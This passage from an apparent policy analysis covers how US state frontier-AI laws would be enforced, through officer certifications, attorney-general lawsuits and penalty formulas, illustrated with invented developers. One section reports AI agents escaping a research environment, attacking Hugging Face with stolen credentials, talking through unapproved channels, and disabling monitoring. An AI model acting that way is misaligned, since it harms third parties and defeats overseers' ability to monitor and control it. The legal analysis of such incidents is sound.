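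However, the ban applies only when a company makes a statement. Ostrander must publish a framework, reports on new models and a summary of its audit, but nobody at the company has to declare that it followed the framework. A cautious lawyer would tell the chief executive to say as little as possible about compliance, but an annual certification would remove that option.

The other Illinois document is the yearly **disclosure statement**, which the earlier table of laws lists as a registration. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current one. A privately held developer has to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it has to name only owners of 50% or more. The developer must renew the statement each year, and sooner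 if the information changes materially or the model's ownership changes. It also pays a share of the state's costs for running the system.

If a developer fails to file or to correct false information, the emergency management agency can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, which Ostrander earns in less than five hours. The agency will also publish a list of the developers that have filed. Being listed shows only that a company has submitted its details, though some readers may mistake it for a safety approval.

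California does not require an officer's certification either. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main duties under SB 53, and none is a signed yearly certification. As in Illinois, a large developer can face a civil penalty for materially false statements about its compliance.

New York does not require an executive to certify compliance either. An earlier version of the RAISE Act from the New York State Senate required a yearly audit signed by the lead auditor and banned knowingly false statements in the required documents, but it did not require this certification. The amended act has a disclosure statement similar to the one in Illinois, covering identity, contacts and ownership, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

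Developers will file that statement with New York's Department of Financial Services, where a new office can make rules under the act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It is unclear whether those rules could require a certification. But the department has more relevant experience than most regulators, because it already collects yearly cybersecurity certifications.

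### New York's cybersecurity certification

The New York State Department of Financial Services' cybersecurity rule, 23 NYCRR Part 500, covers banks, insurers and other financial companies that the department licenses. The original regulation required senior management to take responsibility for the company's cybersecurity program and file an annual certification of compliance.

According to JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?*, a company originally could not certify compliance if it had found any noncompliance during the year, however minor the problem was and however quickly the company fixed it. A company that discovered a small gap in June and closed it in a week could not truthfully certify the following April, while a competitor that had never looked for gaps could sign without knowingly lying.

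Under the revised rule, section 500.17(b), companies can either certify that they materially complied during the previous year or file an acknowledgment of noncompliance. In the acknowledgment, the company must identify every section it did not materially comply with, describe the nature and extent of the noncompliance, and either give a timetable for fixing it or confirm that it has already done so.

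The company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign whichever form it files. At a frontier developer, the equivalent signatories would be the chief executive and the head of safety. The chief executive has the authority to hold back a release and the head of safety should know whether the tests are finished, so neither could easily claim to have left the matter to the other. The rule does less for very small firms, where one person may hold both roles. Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, written for insurance agents, explains that such a person signs twice.

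Companies do not attach evidence to their filing, but they must keep the supporting records for five years. JD Supra reported that under the original rule they also could not rely on an affiliate's certification. A similar provision would be useful for AI, because a laboratory and its parent company could each assume that the other had checked.

The department has penalized false certificates. In a 2021 settlement, National Securities Corporation, a licensed insurance company, agreed to pay $3 million. The department found that it had certified compliance for 2019 without fully introducing multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. The settlement also covered security breaches that the company had failed to report, so it is impossible to tell how much of the penalty was for the certificate. The case came out of an investigation into breaches, so a company that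 signed carelessly but was never hacked might not have attracted attention.

### Sarbanes-Oxley

The best-known officer's certification in the United States comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the collapse of Enron. The Act sets out two certifications for companies that file public accounts.

Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They also take responsibility for internal controls and confirm that they have evaluated them and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by people who work on those controls.

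Section 906 adds criminal penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if she does so willfully.

These penalties are severe, but imposing them requires proving what the officer knew. Richard Scrushy, who had run the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial over such a certification. Several of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in an accounting fraud. Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count.

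Sarbanes-Oxley is weaker evidence for AI certification than its fame suggests. The act also created a regulator for auditors and tightened the rules on internal controls, so any later improvement in company accounts could have come from those changes instead of the signed certifications. Finance officers also certify against detailed accounting standards that took decades to develop, whereas a frontier developer's officer would certify against a document that her own company wrote.

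Section 302's approach to internal controls would transfer more easily to frontier AI. An officer can certify that she recently checked the release process and told the auditor about the weaknesses she found, even though she can't promise that a model is safe.

### What an officer should see before signing

If Illinois had copied the New York rule, Ostrander's chief executive would have to sign the certification for 2028 by 15 April 2029. She could not check everything herself, so she would ask the people in charge of each area for a signed account of their part.

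| Who reports to her | What they put on record | What her staff compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Head of testing | When the team fixed each test plan, when the results arrived and which version it tested | The outside testers' original emails |
| Chair of the release committee | When the committee approved each model and which papers it had | The dates on which results arrived |
| Head of engineering | When customers first received each version, and every later change to filters or settings | The approvals and the versions tested |
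| Head of security | Known attempts to reach unreleased model weights, and any exceptions to the access rules | Access logs |
| Incident manager | Every event that staff considered reporting, when they learned of it and what they decided | The 72-hour reporting deadline |
| General counsel | Every public claim about risk or compliance, with its source | All the other accounts |

Asking for dates on the form can reveal a problem that a yes-or-no question would miss. If the question were "Did we follow the release rule?", the head of testing and the committee chair could both answer yes in good faith, because each assumed that the other had waited. If they have to give dates, one writes 3 March, the other writes 5 March, and anyone who compares the two forms will see the problem.

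Keeping the reporting chain short also helps. If a problem has to go through three layers of managers, and each layer passes it on 80% of the time, it will reach the chief executive only about half the time (0.8^3 is 0.51). She should therefore get the original accounts rather than a summary of summaries, and her staff should check a few of them against the logs.

Because of the early release in March, she could not truthfully certify material compliance. She would instead file an acknowledgment describing the release, why it happened and what Ostrander had changed. If the only problem had been one set of minutes filed 11 days late, she could have certified and mentioned the delay.

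It seems better for the signer to certify compliance before the auditor reports, so that the auditor can test what she signed. Waiting would give her better information, but she might then just repeat the auditor's conclusion instead of giving a separate opinion. If she signs first and the audit finds something she missed, she can correct the certificate, and the regulator learns that Ostrander's internal checks didn't catch it.

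### Routine paperwork and reasons not to ask

A common objection, which has considerable merit, is that executives will come to sign the certification each year without thinking. If companies file no supporting evidence, a regulator can't tell a careful certificate from a careless one, and after five years without incident the legal department will have a template. Requiring the officer to describe what she reviewed, as SB 1047 did, makes a careless signature easier to spot. Spot checks would also help. With perhaps ten large developers, a regulator could request supporting records from two or three each year, and every chief executive would know that her company would eventually be checked.

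The more worrying objection is that certification rewards executives for not asking questions. Perjury law and section 906 both punish knowing falsehoods, so an officer who never learns about the early release is safer than one who hears about it and signs anyway. The signed accounts from her managers could even protect her, since she can produce six signatures and say that her staff misled her.

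The strength of this incentive depends on the legal test. Suppose Ostrander's chief executive asked no questions before signing a statement that the company had followed its framework.

- **If the law punishes only knowing lies**, she has a good defense, because she believed the statement.
- **If the statement must also be reasonable**, as under the Illinois exception, she is in trouble, because she had an easy way to check and didn't use it.
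- **If she must describe how she verified compliance**, as under SB 1047, she has to admit that she did nothing or invent a review that never took place. The invention would be a knowing lie and much easier to prove.

A sensible law would combine these. It would impose civil penalties for certificates that no reasonable officer would have signed and reserve any criminal penalties for knowing lies.

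Honest companies would still take a legal risk, because an attorney general could quote a signed acknowledgment of noncompliance in a complaint against them. If every acknowledgment led to a lawsuit, companies would soon go back to certifying compliance and hoping that no violation came to light. The New York rule's choice between certifying compliance and acknowledging noncompliance will only produce honest answers if the regulator treats a company that reports its own early release and fixes the cause noticeably better than one that hides it.

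## How an attorney general would bring a case

Test results, audit reports and signed statements lead to a penalty only if an attorney general goes to court. The attorney general has to find the breach, obtain the evidence, choose a law that fits and prove what it requires. The closest example is the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. He relied on older laws about unfair competition and public nuisance, so the case may not show how courts will interpret the new AI statutes. But it has already gone through the early stages that any such case would go through.

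### How the office finds out

Ostrander released a model on 4 March 2028, a day before its safeguard test results arrived. If the Illinois attorney general had to wait for the audit, she would not learn of this until 2 March 2029, and her copy of the audit would have the dates blacked out.

An incident report would come much faster, within 72 hours, but Ostrander would not have to file one because an early release is not in itself a critical safety incident. Members of the public can also report incidents. Illinois officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. In California, developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days (McGuireWoods, 2025). The attorney general there may therefore depend on that office to notice a problem.

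For the early release, the best source would probably be an employee who knew the dates at the time. Illinois protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline if they have reasonable cause to believe the company broke the Act. A salesperson who had promised the model to a customer for 4 March would probably not be a covered employee. But legislators also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act, which now protects any employee who discloses a violation in good faith. Neither rule clearly protects an outside evaluator who fears losing a contract.

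The victim of an attack by AI agents sometimes learns of it before the developer does. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. No audit or certificate would have revealed the loss of control sooner, because OpenAI did not know about it.

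The U.S. House bill would add another source. An IVO that found a very large developer violating the rules on adequacy assessments could refer the violation directly to the U.S. attorney general and participating states.

### Getting the evidence

An investigation often starts with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September and served the company with a subpoena around the end of that month. In his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), he described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company.

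The California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI then sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. But OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

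Bonta sued about seven weeks after the subpoena, without the answers he had asked for. Once a lawsuit begins, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can order a reluctant party to cooperate. An attorney general who has enough to state a plausible case can therefore sue first and gather more evidence later.

The Illinois attorney general may need to do the same, because the Act itself gives her no subpoena power. If Ostrander misled customers, she could probably use her investigative powers under the state's Consumer Fraud Act. If the company violated its framework without misleading anyone, it is less clear that those powers would apply.

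The attorney general would need only three records to prove the early release: the committee's minutes from 3 March, the deployment log from 4 March and the testers' email from 5 March. The testers should have their own copy of the email, so Ostrander could not hide that date by refusing to cooperate. The auditor's working papers might also help.

### The five grounds for a penalty in Illinois

Section 25 of the Illinois Act lists five failures for which a large developer can face a civil penalty.

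| Ground | What the attorney general would have to prove | How Ostrander might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to publish or send a required document that meets the Act's terms | The document was due, and it was missing or deficient | It blacks out dates in the audit report without justifying the redactions |
| Making a false or misleading statement about risk or compliance | The statement was materially false or misleading | Its chief executive tells a conference that every test finished before release |
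| Failing to have an independent audit | Nobody carried out an audit that met the Act's requirements | It hires a firm that owns its shares |
| Failing to report a critical safety incident | The event met the definition, and the company knew enough to report it | It loses control of a model, someone is hurt and it tells nobody |
| Failing to comply with its own framework | What the framework required that day, and what the company did | It releases the model on 4 March without the test results |

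As in most civil cases, the attorney general would have to show that her account is more likely than not to be true. The last ground would be the easiest to prove against Ostrander. She would compare the release date with the date of the results, and would not have to show that the model was dangerous, that anyone was hurt or that anyone meant to break the rule.

Section 25 does not provide for damages or injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it), so a judge who ruled against Ostrander could not use that section to make it withdraw the model or compensate a customer. The Act also creates no private right to sue. Section 30 preserves remedies under other laws, so a victim or the attorney general can still use those.

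Some violations of the Illinois Act are not among the five grounds. One is retaliation against a whistleblower, so an employee whom Ostrander fired for reporting the early release would have to sue under the general Whistleblower Act. Another is a developer's failure to meet a designated federal standard after choosing to comply that way. The attorney general could collect the main penalty for that failure only if it also fit one of the five grounds.

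### What the company could argue

Ostrander's lawyers would probably start with the wording of its framework. If the first customers received a "preview", the lawyers could argue that the company had not yet released the model. A court might interpret an unclear promise against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts, but nobody has tested this with a safety framework.

A developer could also point to an audit report that found substantial compliance. This would be of limited help because section 25 penalizes a developer that "fails to comply" with its framework and does not mention substantial compliance. Read literally, it would cover even Ostrander's 11-day delay in filing minutes. The severity of a violation affects only the size of the penalty, so developers depend on the attorney general's judgment to keep trivial cases out of court.

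The Act's good-faith exception covers only misleading statements. If Ostrander's committee honestly believed that testing was over, the company would still have broken its rule.

A company near the legal thresholds could argue that the Act did not cover it, for example because its revenue was too low or its model used too little computing power. A developer based outside Illinois could also argue that the state has no authority over a release decision made in San Francisco, or that federal law overrides the state's rules. Courts could take years to resolve these arguments, even if nobody disputed the dates.

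### Why the case would probably settle

Enforcement cases against large companies usually end in a settlement. Ostrander could easily spend more on lawyers than the $1 million maximum penalty for a first violation, and a trial might make its internal messages public. By settling, the attorney general would avoid the risk of losing and free her staff for other work.

A settlement could also give the state things that section 25 does not. Ostrander might agree to let an outsider check its test dates before each release over the next three years. If a judge included that promise in a court order, breaking it could put the company in contempt of court.

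Companies that settle often admit nothing, and a settlement leaves no ruling on what the law means. After several settlements, other developers might still not know whether a preview counts as a release. The attorney general could help by publishing the facts and explaining which part of the framework the company had broken.

### California, New York and the federal bill

Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under California's SB 53, according to McGuireWoods. Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, but only for injunctions and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025).

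New York's attorney general will enforce the RAISE Act from January 2027 and may need the disclosure statements that developers file with the Department of Financial Services. She can also sue businesses for repeated fraud or illegality under section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, an older and very broad provision, and ask for an injunction, restitution or damages.

The FRONTIER Act would let courts issue injunctions as well as impose penalties. Its transparency rules would also make smaller frontier developers liable, which avoids the gap in Illinois. But its ban on false statements covers only what a developer knowingly misstates in the report that accompanies a model, while the Illinois ban would also cover a careless claim at a conference.

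State attorneys general could sue under the federal bill if they had opted in to receive its reports, but the US attorney general would have priority:

1. The state would send the US attorney general written notice and a copy of its complaint before filing, or at the same time if earlier notice was not feasible.
2. The US attorney general could join the case, be heard on any issue and appeal.
3. If she had already sued the same developer over the same violation, no state could file its own case while hers was pending.
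4. If she sued after a state did, the court would pause the overlapping part of the state's case.
5. The state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits.

These rules would spare a developer from fighting several cases over one violation, but they would also let an administration friendly to the company take over a strong state case and settle it cheaply. If the settlement counted as a binding resolution on the merits, the state could not resume its own case. The bill would be safer if it let states object to a settlement, or at least required a judge to decide whether the terms were adequate.

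The transparency section also contains a drafting mistake. Its rule blocking later state suits cites the paragraph on suits by state attorneys general, although it is clearly meant to cite the one on suits by the US attorney general. The matching rule for adequacy assessments has the right reference. Congress could easily correct the mistake, but until it did, a state might argue that the transparency rule did not block its case.

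### Damages, and who gets the money

Civil penalties do not pay for anyone's losses. In Illinois, the money goes into a fund for the attorney general's projects.

The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature sent to the governor would have gone further, letting the attorney general seek monetary damages, punitive damages, an injunction and legal costs in addition to civil penalties. Punitive damages would have required clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, California's usual standard. Companies could not have used contracts to shift their liability to customers. A court could have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had organized themselves to avoid paying.

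To prove a breach of the bill's central duty, the attorney general would have had to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The court could have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how its precautions compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it investigated the risks. No single factor would have decided the case. The bill would have sent the penalties to a state law enforcement fund, but it did not explain how the attorney general should distribute any damages among victims.

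Even without such a provision, a state can sometimes sue over harm to its residents under the doctrine of *parens patriae*. In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that the state needs an interest of its own, separate from the interests of particular private parties. Protecting the health or economic well-being of a substantial part of its population can be enough. If one of Ostrander's models shut down hospitals across Illinois, the state would have a strong argument. If the model damaged only one company's servers, that company would normally have to sue for itself.

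An attorney general could also bring a public nuisance claim. In California, a public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Hugging Face is one company, so Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer.

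Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. California courts held paint makers responsible for lead paint in homes, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million to help remove it. Two years later, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. Bonta's theory may be stronger than either of those cases because he is challenging OpenAI's own testing rather than a product it had already sold, but much of the harm he describes has not happened yet.

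Consumer-protection law covers deception. In Illinois, the attorney general can seek an injunction and restitution, and people who lost money because of a deceptive claim can sue on their own. A customer who paid for Ostrander's model because the company falsely claimed that tests had been completed might be able to sue. Someone who was hurt by the model but never bought anything would usually have to rely on tort law, which covers injuries outside a contract.

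In a negligence case, the victim would have to prove that Ostrander failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Illinois courts can treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, but they would first have to decide whether the new Act is that kind of law. Causation could be much harder to prove. If a criminal used Ostrander's model to plan an attack, the company would say that he could have done it without the model.

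| What a court can order | Who benefits |
|---|---|
| Civil penalty | The state |
| Disgorgement, which makes a company give up its profits from misconduct | Not necessarily the victims |
| Restitution | People who lost money or property |
| Damages in a private suit | The person or company that sued |
| Damages in a suit by the state | The state, or residents if the judgment or settlement provides for them |
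| Abatement of a nuisance | People exposed to the hazard, because the money pays to remove it |
| Injunction | People whom the conduct might otherwise harm |

### Would the Hugging Face attack have counted in Illinois?

According to California's complaint, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a research environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The Associated Press reported that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The Illinois Act was not in force at the time of the attack, in July 2026, so OpenAI could not have broken it. But the attack is a good test of the Act's definition of a critical safety incident.

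| Kind of incident | Does it require death or injury? | How the public facts compare |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Yes | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Not always; more than $1 billion in property damage is enough | It was an autonomous cyberattack, but without reported harm on this scale |
| Loss of control of a model | Yes | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported death or injury |
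| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No | Arguable |

Only the last category could plausibly apply, and only if the deception also demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Using stolen credentials deceives Hugging Face, not OpenAI, and escaping through a software flaw does not necessarily involve deception. The agents' communications are better evidence of deception. OpenAI said the attack showed that agents can "collaborate through unapproved channels", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Using those channels could well be deceptive if the agents chose them to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, but probably not if they just found a convenient place to exchange files.

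OpenAI could reply that this happened during an evaluation. But the evaluation tested hacking ability, and the Act's exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI would have a better argument about catastrophic risk, because the agents attacked one company and nobody has reported damage to critical infrastructure. The state would answer that hundreds of agents carried out an attack for days without OpenAI noticing, so they might have been able to do something much worse.

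On the public facts, a court could rule either way. This seems like a serious weakness in the definition, since a state would presumably want to hear within days about hundreds of AI agents attacking a real company. Under the FRONTIER Act, loss of control would be enough on its own.

Even if Illinois law had applied, the 72-hour clock would have started only when OpenAI had enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident had occurred. OpenAI says it heard about the attack from Hugging Face, so the clock could not have started before then. A developer with worse monitoring therefore gets a later deadline.

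A later case fits the deception category better. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This sounds much more like subverting the developer's oversight, and it apparently happened during ordinary use rather than in a deception test. An attorney general would still have to prove that the agents used deception and that their behavior demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

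OpenAI did have to follow California's SB 53, which was in force in July. Its four categories are very similar, so the same difficulty arises there.

### The enforcement record so far

That may be one reason Bonta chose older laws. His complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, not SB 53. He is seeking injunctions, restitution, disgorgement and civil penalties, according to International Business Times UK, whereas the remedy SB 53 gives the attorney general is a civil penalty.

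SB 53 could still matter to the case. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, so a state can often use it to enforce other statutes. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its published framework, the same facts might support a claim under SB 53.

OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This is a reasonable point about fairness, but it would be a weak defense, because a company usually cannot excuse a violation by showing that its competitors did the same. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but the state's figure should not be read as a count of confirmed cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

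Other officials are also using existing powers. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* describes an industry-wide investigation by the Federal Trade Commission and a group of 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, that is seeking information about the Hugging Face attack. Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing its work on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a court granted the injunction, outside oversight could become compulsory for OpenAI without a new AI law.

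New York City has enforced an audit requirement for longer. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools must commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) found that few of the hundreds of employers it checked had published one. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law. Employers decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring enough to be covered, so researchers looking at a company's website could not tell whether it was exempt or ignoring the law.

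The New York State Comptroller later reviewed how the city enforced the law. Its auditors rechecked companies that the city agency had already reviewed and found many more potential violations than the agency had. The city had relied heavily on complaints, which works badly when job applicants don't know that software rejected them.

Illinois should be able to find missing audits much more easily. Only a few companies train frontier models, and the state will publish a list of large developers that have registered, so an official could check in an afternoon which of them had published an audit report. But an attorney general who waited for complaints would probably miss Ostrander's early release, because the public is no more likely to notice it than a job applicant is to notice biased software.

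### The staff a case would need

The complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers from Bonta's office below his name. His office had been preparing for this kind of work since at least February, when he said he was building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). A smaller state might not be able to spare even four lawyers for one case.

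The expertise required depends on the violation. A lawyer with a good investigator could prove Ostrander's early release from three dated records. To prove that a model deceived its developer, the office would need people who could examine the model's reasoning, reconstruct what data the monitoring software received and explain both to a judge. Attorneys general could therefore end up pursuing late paperwork and avoiding the incidents that matter most.

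Attorneys general could hire outside experts, but the best-qualified evaluators often already work with the developers. Illinois officials must also limit access to reports about internal use of models to personnel with a specific need to know. The attorney general should decide whether outside experts can see those reports, preferably before an incident makes the decision urgent.

Funding is another problem, because the Illinois attorney general's dedicated income comes from penalties, which arrive only after she wins or settles. Developers in Illinois will pay fees to the emergency management agency to cover the cost of running the Act. The legislature could give the attorney general a share of those fees, which would pay for an engineer before the first case and make her office less dependent on collecting penalties.

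States could also work together on a case and split the cost of a technical team. If 15 states paid equal shares, even a small one could afford to join a difficult case. They would still need to agree on who controlled the evidence and whether one state could settle without the others.

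## Setting the size of penalties and damages

A penalty deters a company only if the company expects to lose more from a breach than it gains. Let *p* be the chance that the state catches the company and makes it pay, *F* the amount it would pay and *g* the gain from the breach. The condition is then p × F > g. The economist Gary Becker made this reasoning famous in 1968, and it gives a quick check on whether a penalty is in the right range.

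Suppose Ostrander released its model a day early to keep a customer from going to a competitor, and the contract brought in $5 million of profit. If the Illinois attorney general had a one-in-four chance of finding out and winning, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to deter the early release. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, so Ostrander would come out $4 million ahead even if the attorney general were certain to win.

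Audits and certifications raise the probability *p*, but it can't go above 1. If the maximum penalty is smaller than the gain from a breach, the breach stays profitable however good the auditor is.

Companies do not always make this calculation. Some executives obey laws that they could profitably break, and others ignore small risks. Courts also rarely impose the maximum penalty on a first offender, so the figures below are upper limits on what a company would pay.

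### One breach under each formula

Pellworth and Dunmore are two more invented developers, with yearly revenues of $40 billion and $501 million respectively. Each spent $500 million on computing power to train a model and released it 90 days before finishing the safeguard tests its framework requires. In this example, the conduct breaks every law in the table, it is each company's first violation, and a court treats it as one continuing breach.

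| Law or bill | Formula for the maximum | Pellworth | Dunmore |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Illinois Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million | $10 million |
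| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $50 million, but only with harm or an imminent risk | $50 million, but only with harm or an imminent risk |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | $1 million per violation per day | $90 million | $90 million, if it counts as a large developer |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.2 billion | €15 million |

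Pellworth earns $1 million in about 13 minutes, while Dunmore needs more than 17 hours. The federal maximum of $90 million would be 0.2% of Pellworth's yearly revenue and 18% of Dunmore's, so a flat amount per day is mild for the richest developers and could be ruinous for a small one. Only the European formula takes about the same share from both. Three percent of Dunmore's turnover is almost exactly $15 million, so the €15 million figure applies to it as long as a euro is worth slightly more than a dollar.

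Suppose that launching early earns Pellworth $300 million in additional profit and that it has an even chance of having to pay a penalty. The expected penalty is at most $500,000 in Illinois, $45 million under the federal bill and $600 million in Europe. Only the European fine could deter Pellworth, and only if it were more than half of the maximum. The European Commission's *Article 101* also requires the breach to be intentional or negligent, whereas the Illinois penalty for breaking a framework has no such condition.

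If Dunmore had spent only $800 million on AI over the previous 36 months, it would be below the federal bill's $1 billion threshold and would not need a framework. Releasing the model before the tests were finished would then not break that part of the bill, and the maximum penalty for the early release would fall from $90 million to zero.

SB 1047 based the penalty on what the model cost to train. The bill valued computing power at average market prices for cloud computing at the time of training, so a company with its own data centers could not have lowered its penalty by claiming that its costs were low. For a model that just met the bill's $100 million threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $10 million. This formula could have imposed a substantial penalty on a well-funded laboratory with almost no revenue, unlike a penalty set as a percentage of revenue.

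However, because the penalty depended on harm or an imminent risk, Pellworth would probably have owed nothing if its tests came back clean after 90 days and nobody had been hurt.

### How the state maximums fell

California and New York both started with higher penalties. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The current text, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, ties the amount to the severity of the violation but sets no higher maximum for repeat offenders.

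The New York bill that reached the governor allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amended version cut both figures by 90%. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the resulting stakes "modest" and wrote that the governor had pressed for much lower penalties. The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, lists the $3 million fine for repeat violations among the protections that go beyond California's.

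Even when the bill had its original figures, the commentary *RTFB the RAISE Act* argued that the drafters were going out of their way to avoid imposing substantial costs on developers. Pellworth brings in $10 million of revenue in a little over two hours.

### What counts as one violation

If each day of a breach were a separate violation, Pellworth's maximum penalty in Illinois would be $268 million, with $1 million for the first day and $3 million for each of the other 89. A court would probably reject this reading. The Illinois General Assembly set a penalty of $1,000 "for each day" that a developer fails to register, but did not use those words in the main penalty section, which suggests that it left them out on purpose.

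An attorney general could more plausibly count by type of failure. Suppose that Ostrander violated its framework by releasing the model early, its chief executive then falsely claimed that every test had finished before the release, and the company later published an audit report with unjustified redactions. The maximum penalty depends on which violations count as "subsequent", which the Act does not settle. It is $7 million if the last two count, but $3 million if a violation is subsequent only after a court has ruled on an earlier one.

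Counting by day ties the maximum penalty to how long a breach lasted, regardless of how dangerous it was. Ostrander's model was on the market for one day before the test results arrived, so the federal maximum for the early release would be $1 million. If Ostrander published a harmless document 90 days late, the maximum would be $90 million. A judge could impose much less for the late document but could not go above $1 million for the release.

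Under the U.S. House bill, a company that defies an emergency order to suspend a model could owe a much larger penalty of $10 million a day, or $900 million over 90 days. Anyone who willfully broke the order could also face up to 10 years in prison. These penalties seem large enough to matter even to Pellworth, but they would apply only after the Commerce Secretary issued an order.

A small penalty per violation can lead to a large payment when there are many violations. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over five years to settle a lawsuit about facial recognition on Facebook. The state's biometric privacy law requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing data such as the shape of a face. It allows a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, one-fortieth of the Illinois maximum for a first violation. At $25,000 each, 56,000 violations would be enough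 to reach $1.4 billion, and Texas alleged that Facebook had captured facial data from millions of people.

In May 2025 Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion over claims about location tracking, private browsing and biometric data. The state relied on the same biometric law and its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Neither company admitted wrongdoing, and no court ruled on how many violations had occurred, so the settlements reflect the state's bargaining position rather than what the law would have required.

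An attorney general has far fewer violations to count under the frontier AI laws than under privacy laws. A privacy violation can have a million victims, each with a separate claim to consent, while a developer has one framework and perhaps four releases a year. If Pellworth's chief executive made one false claim on a website that 10 million people read, it would probably still count as one statement.

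This is another reason older laws may be more useful to an attorney general. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the Unfair Competition Law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. But in 2022, a California appeals court approved a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. Nobody yet knows what would count as one violation when AI agents escape from a test. A court could count each agent, each computer they broke into or the whole incident.

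Legislators could avoid much of this uncertainty by defining the unit for each duty. Counting by day makes sense for a missing document, because the company can stop the count by publishing it. For an early release, it would make more sense to count each model and base the penalty on the size of the risk or on what the company earned before it finished the tests.

### The argument over small penalties

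Supporters of a $1 million maximum can argue that a company would lose more than the penalty itself. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a law firm's guide, warns developers that they could also lose goodwill among AI users. A bank or hospital might have a contract that lets it drop a supplier for breaking safety law. An insurer might raise the developer's premiums, and anyone the model later injured could cite the violation in court. If the publicity reduced spending by Pellworth's customers by 1% for a year, the company would lose $400 million in revenue, 400 times the penalty.

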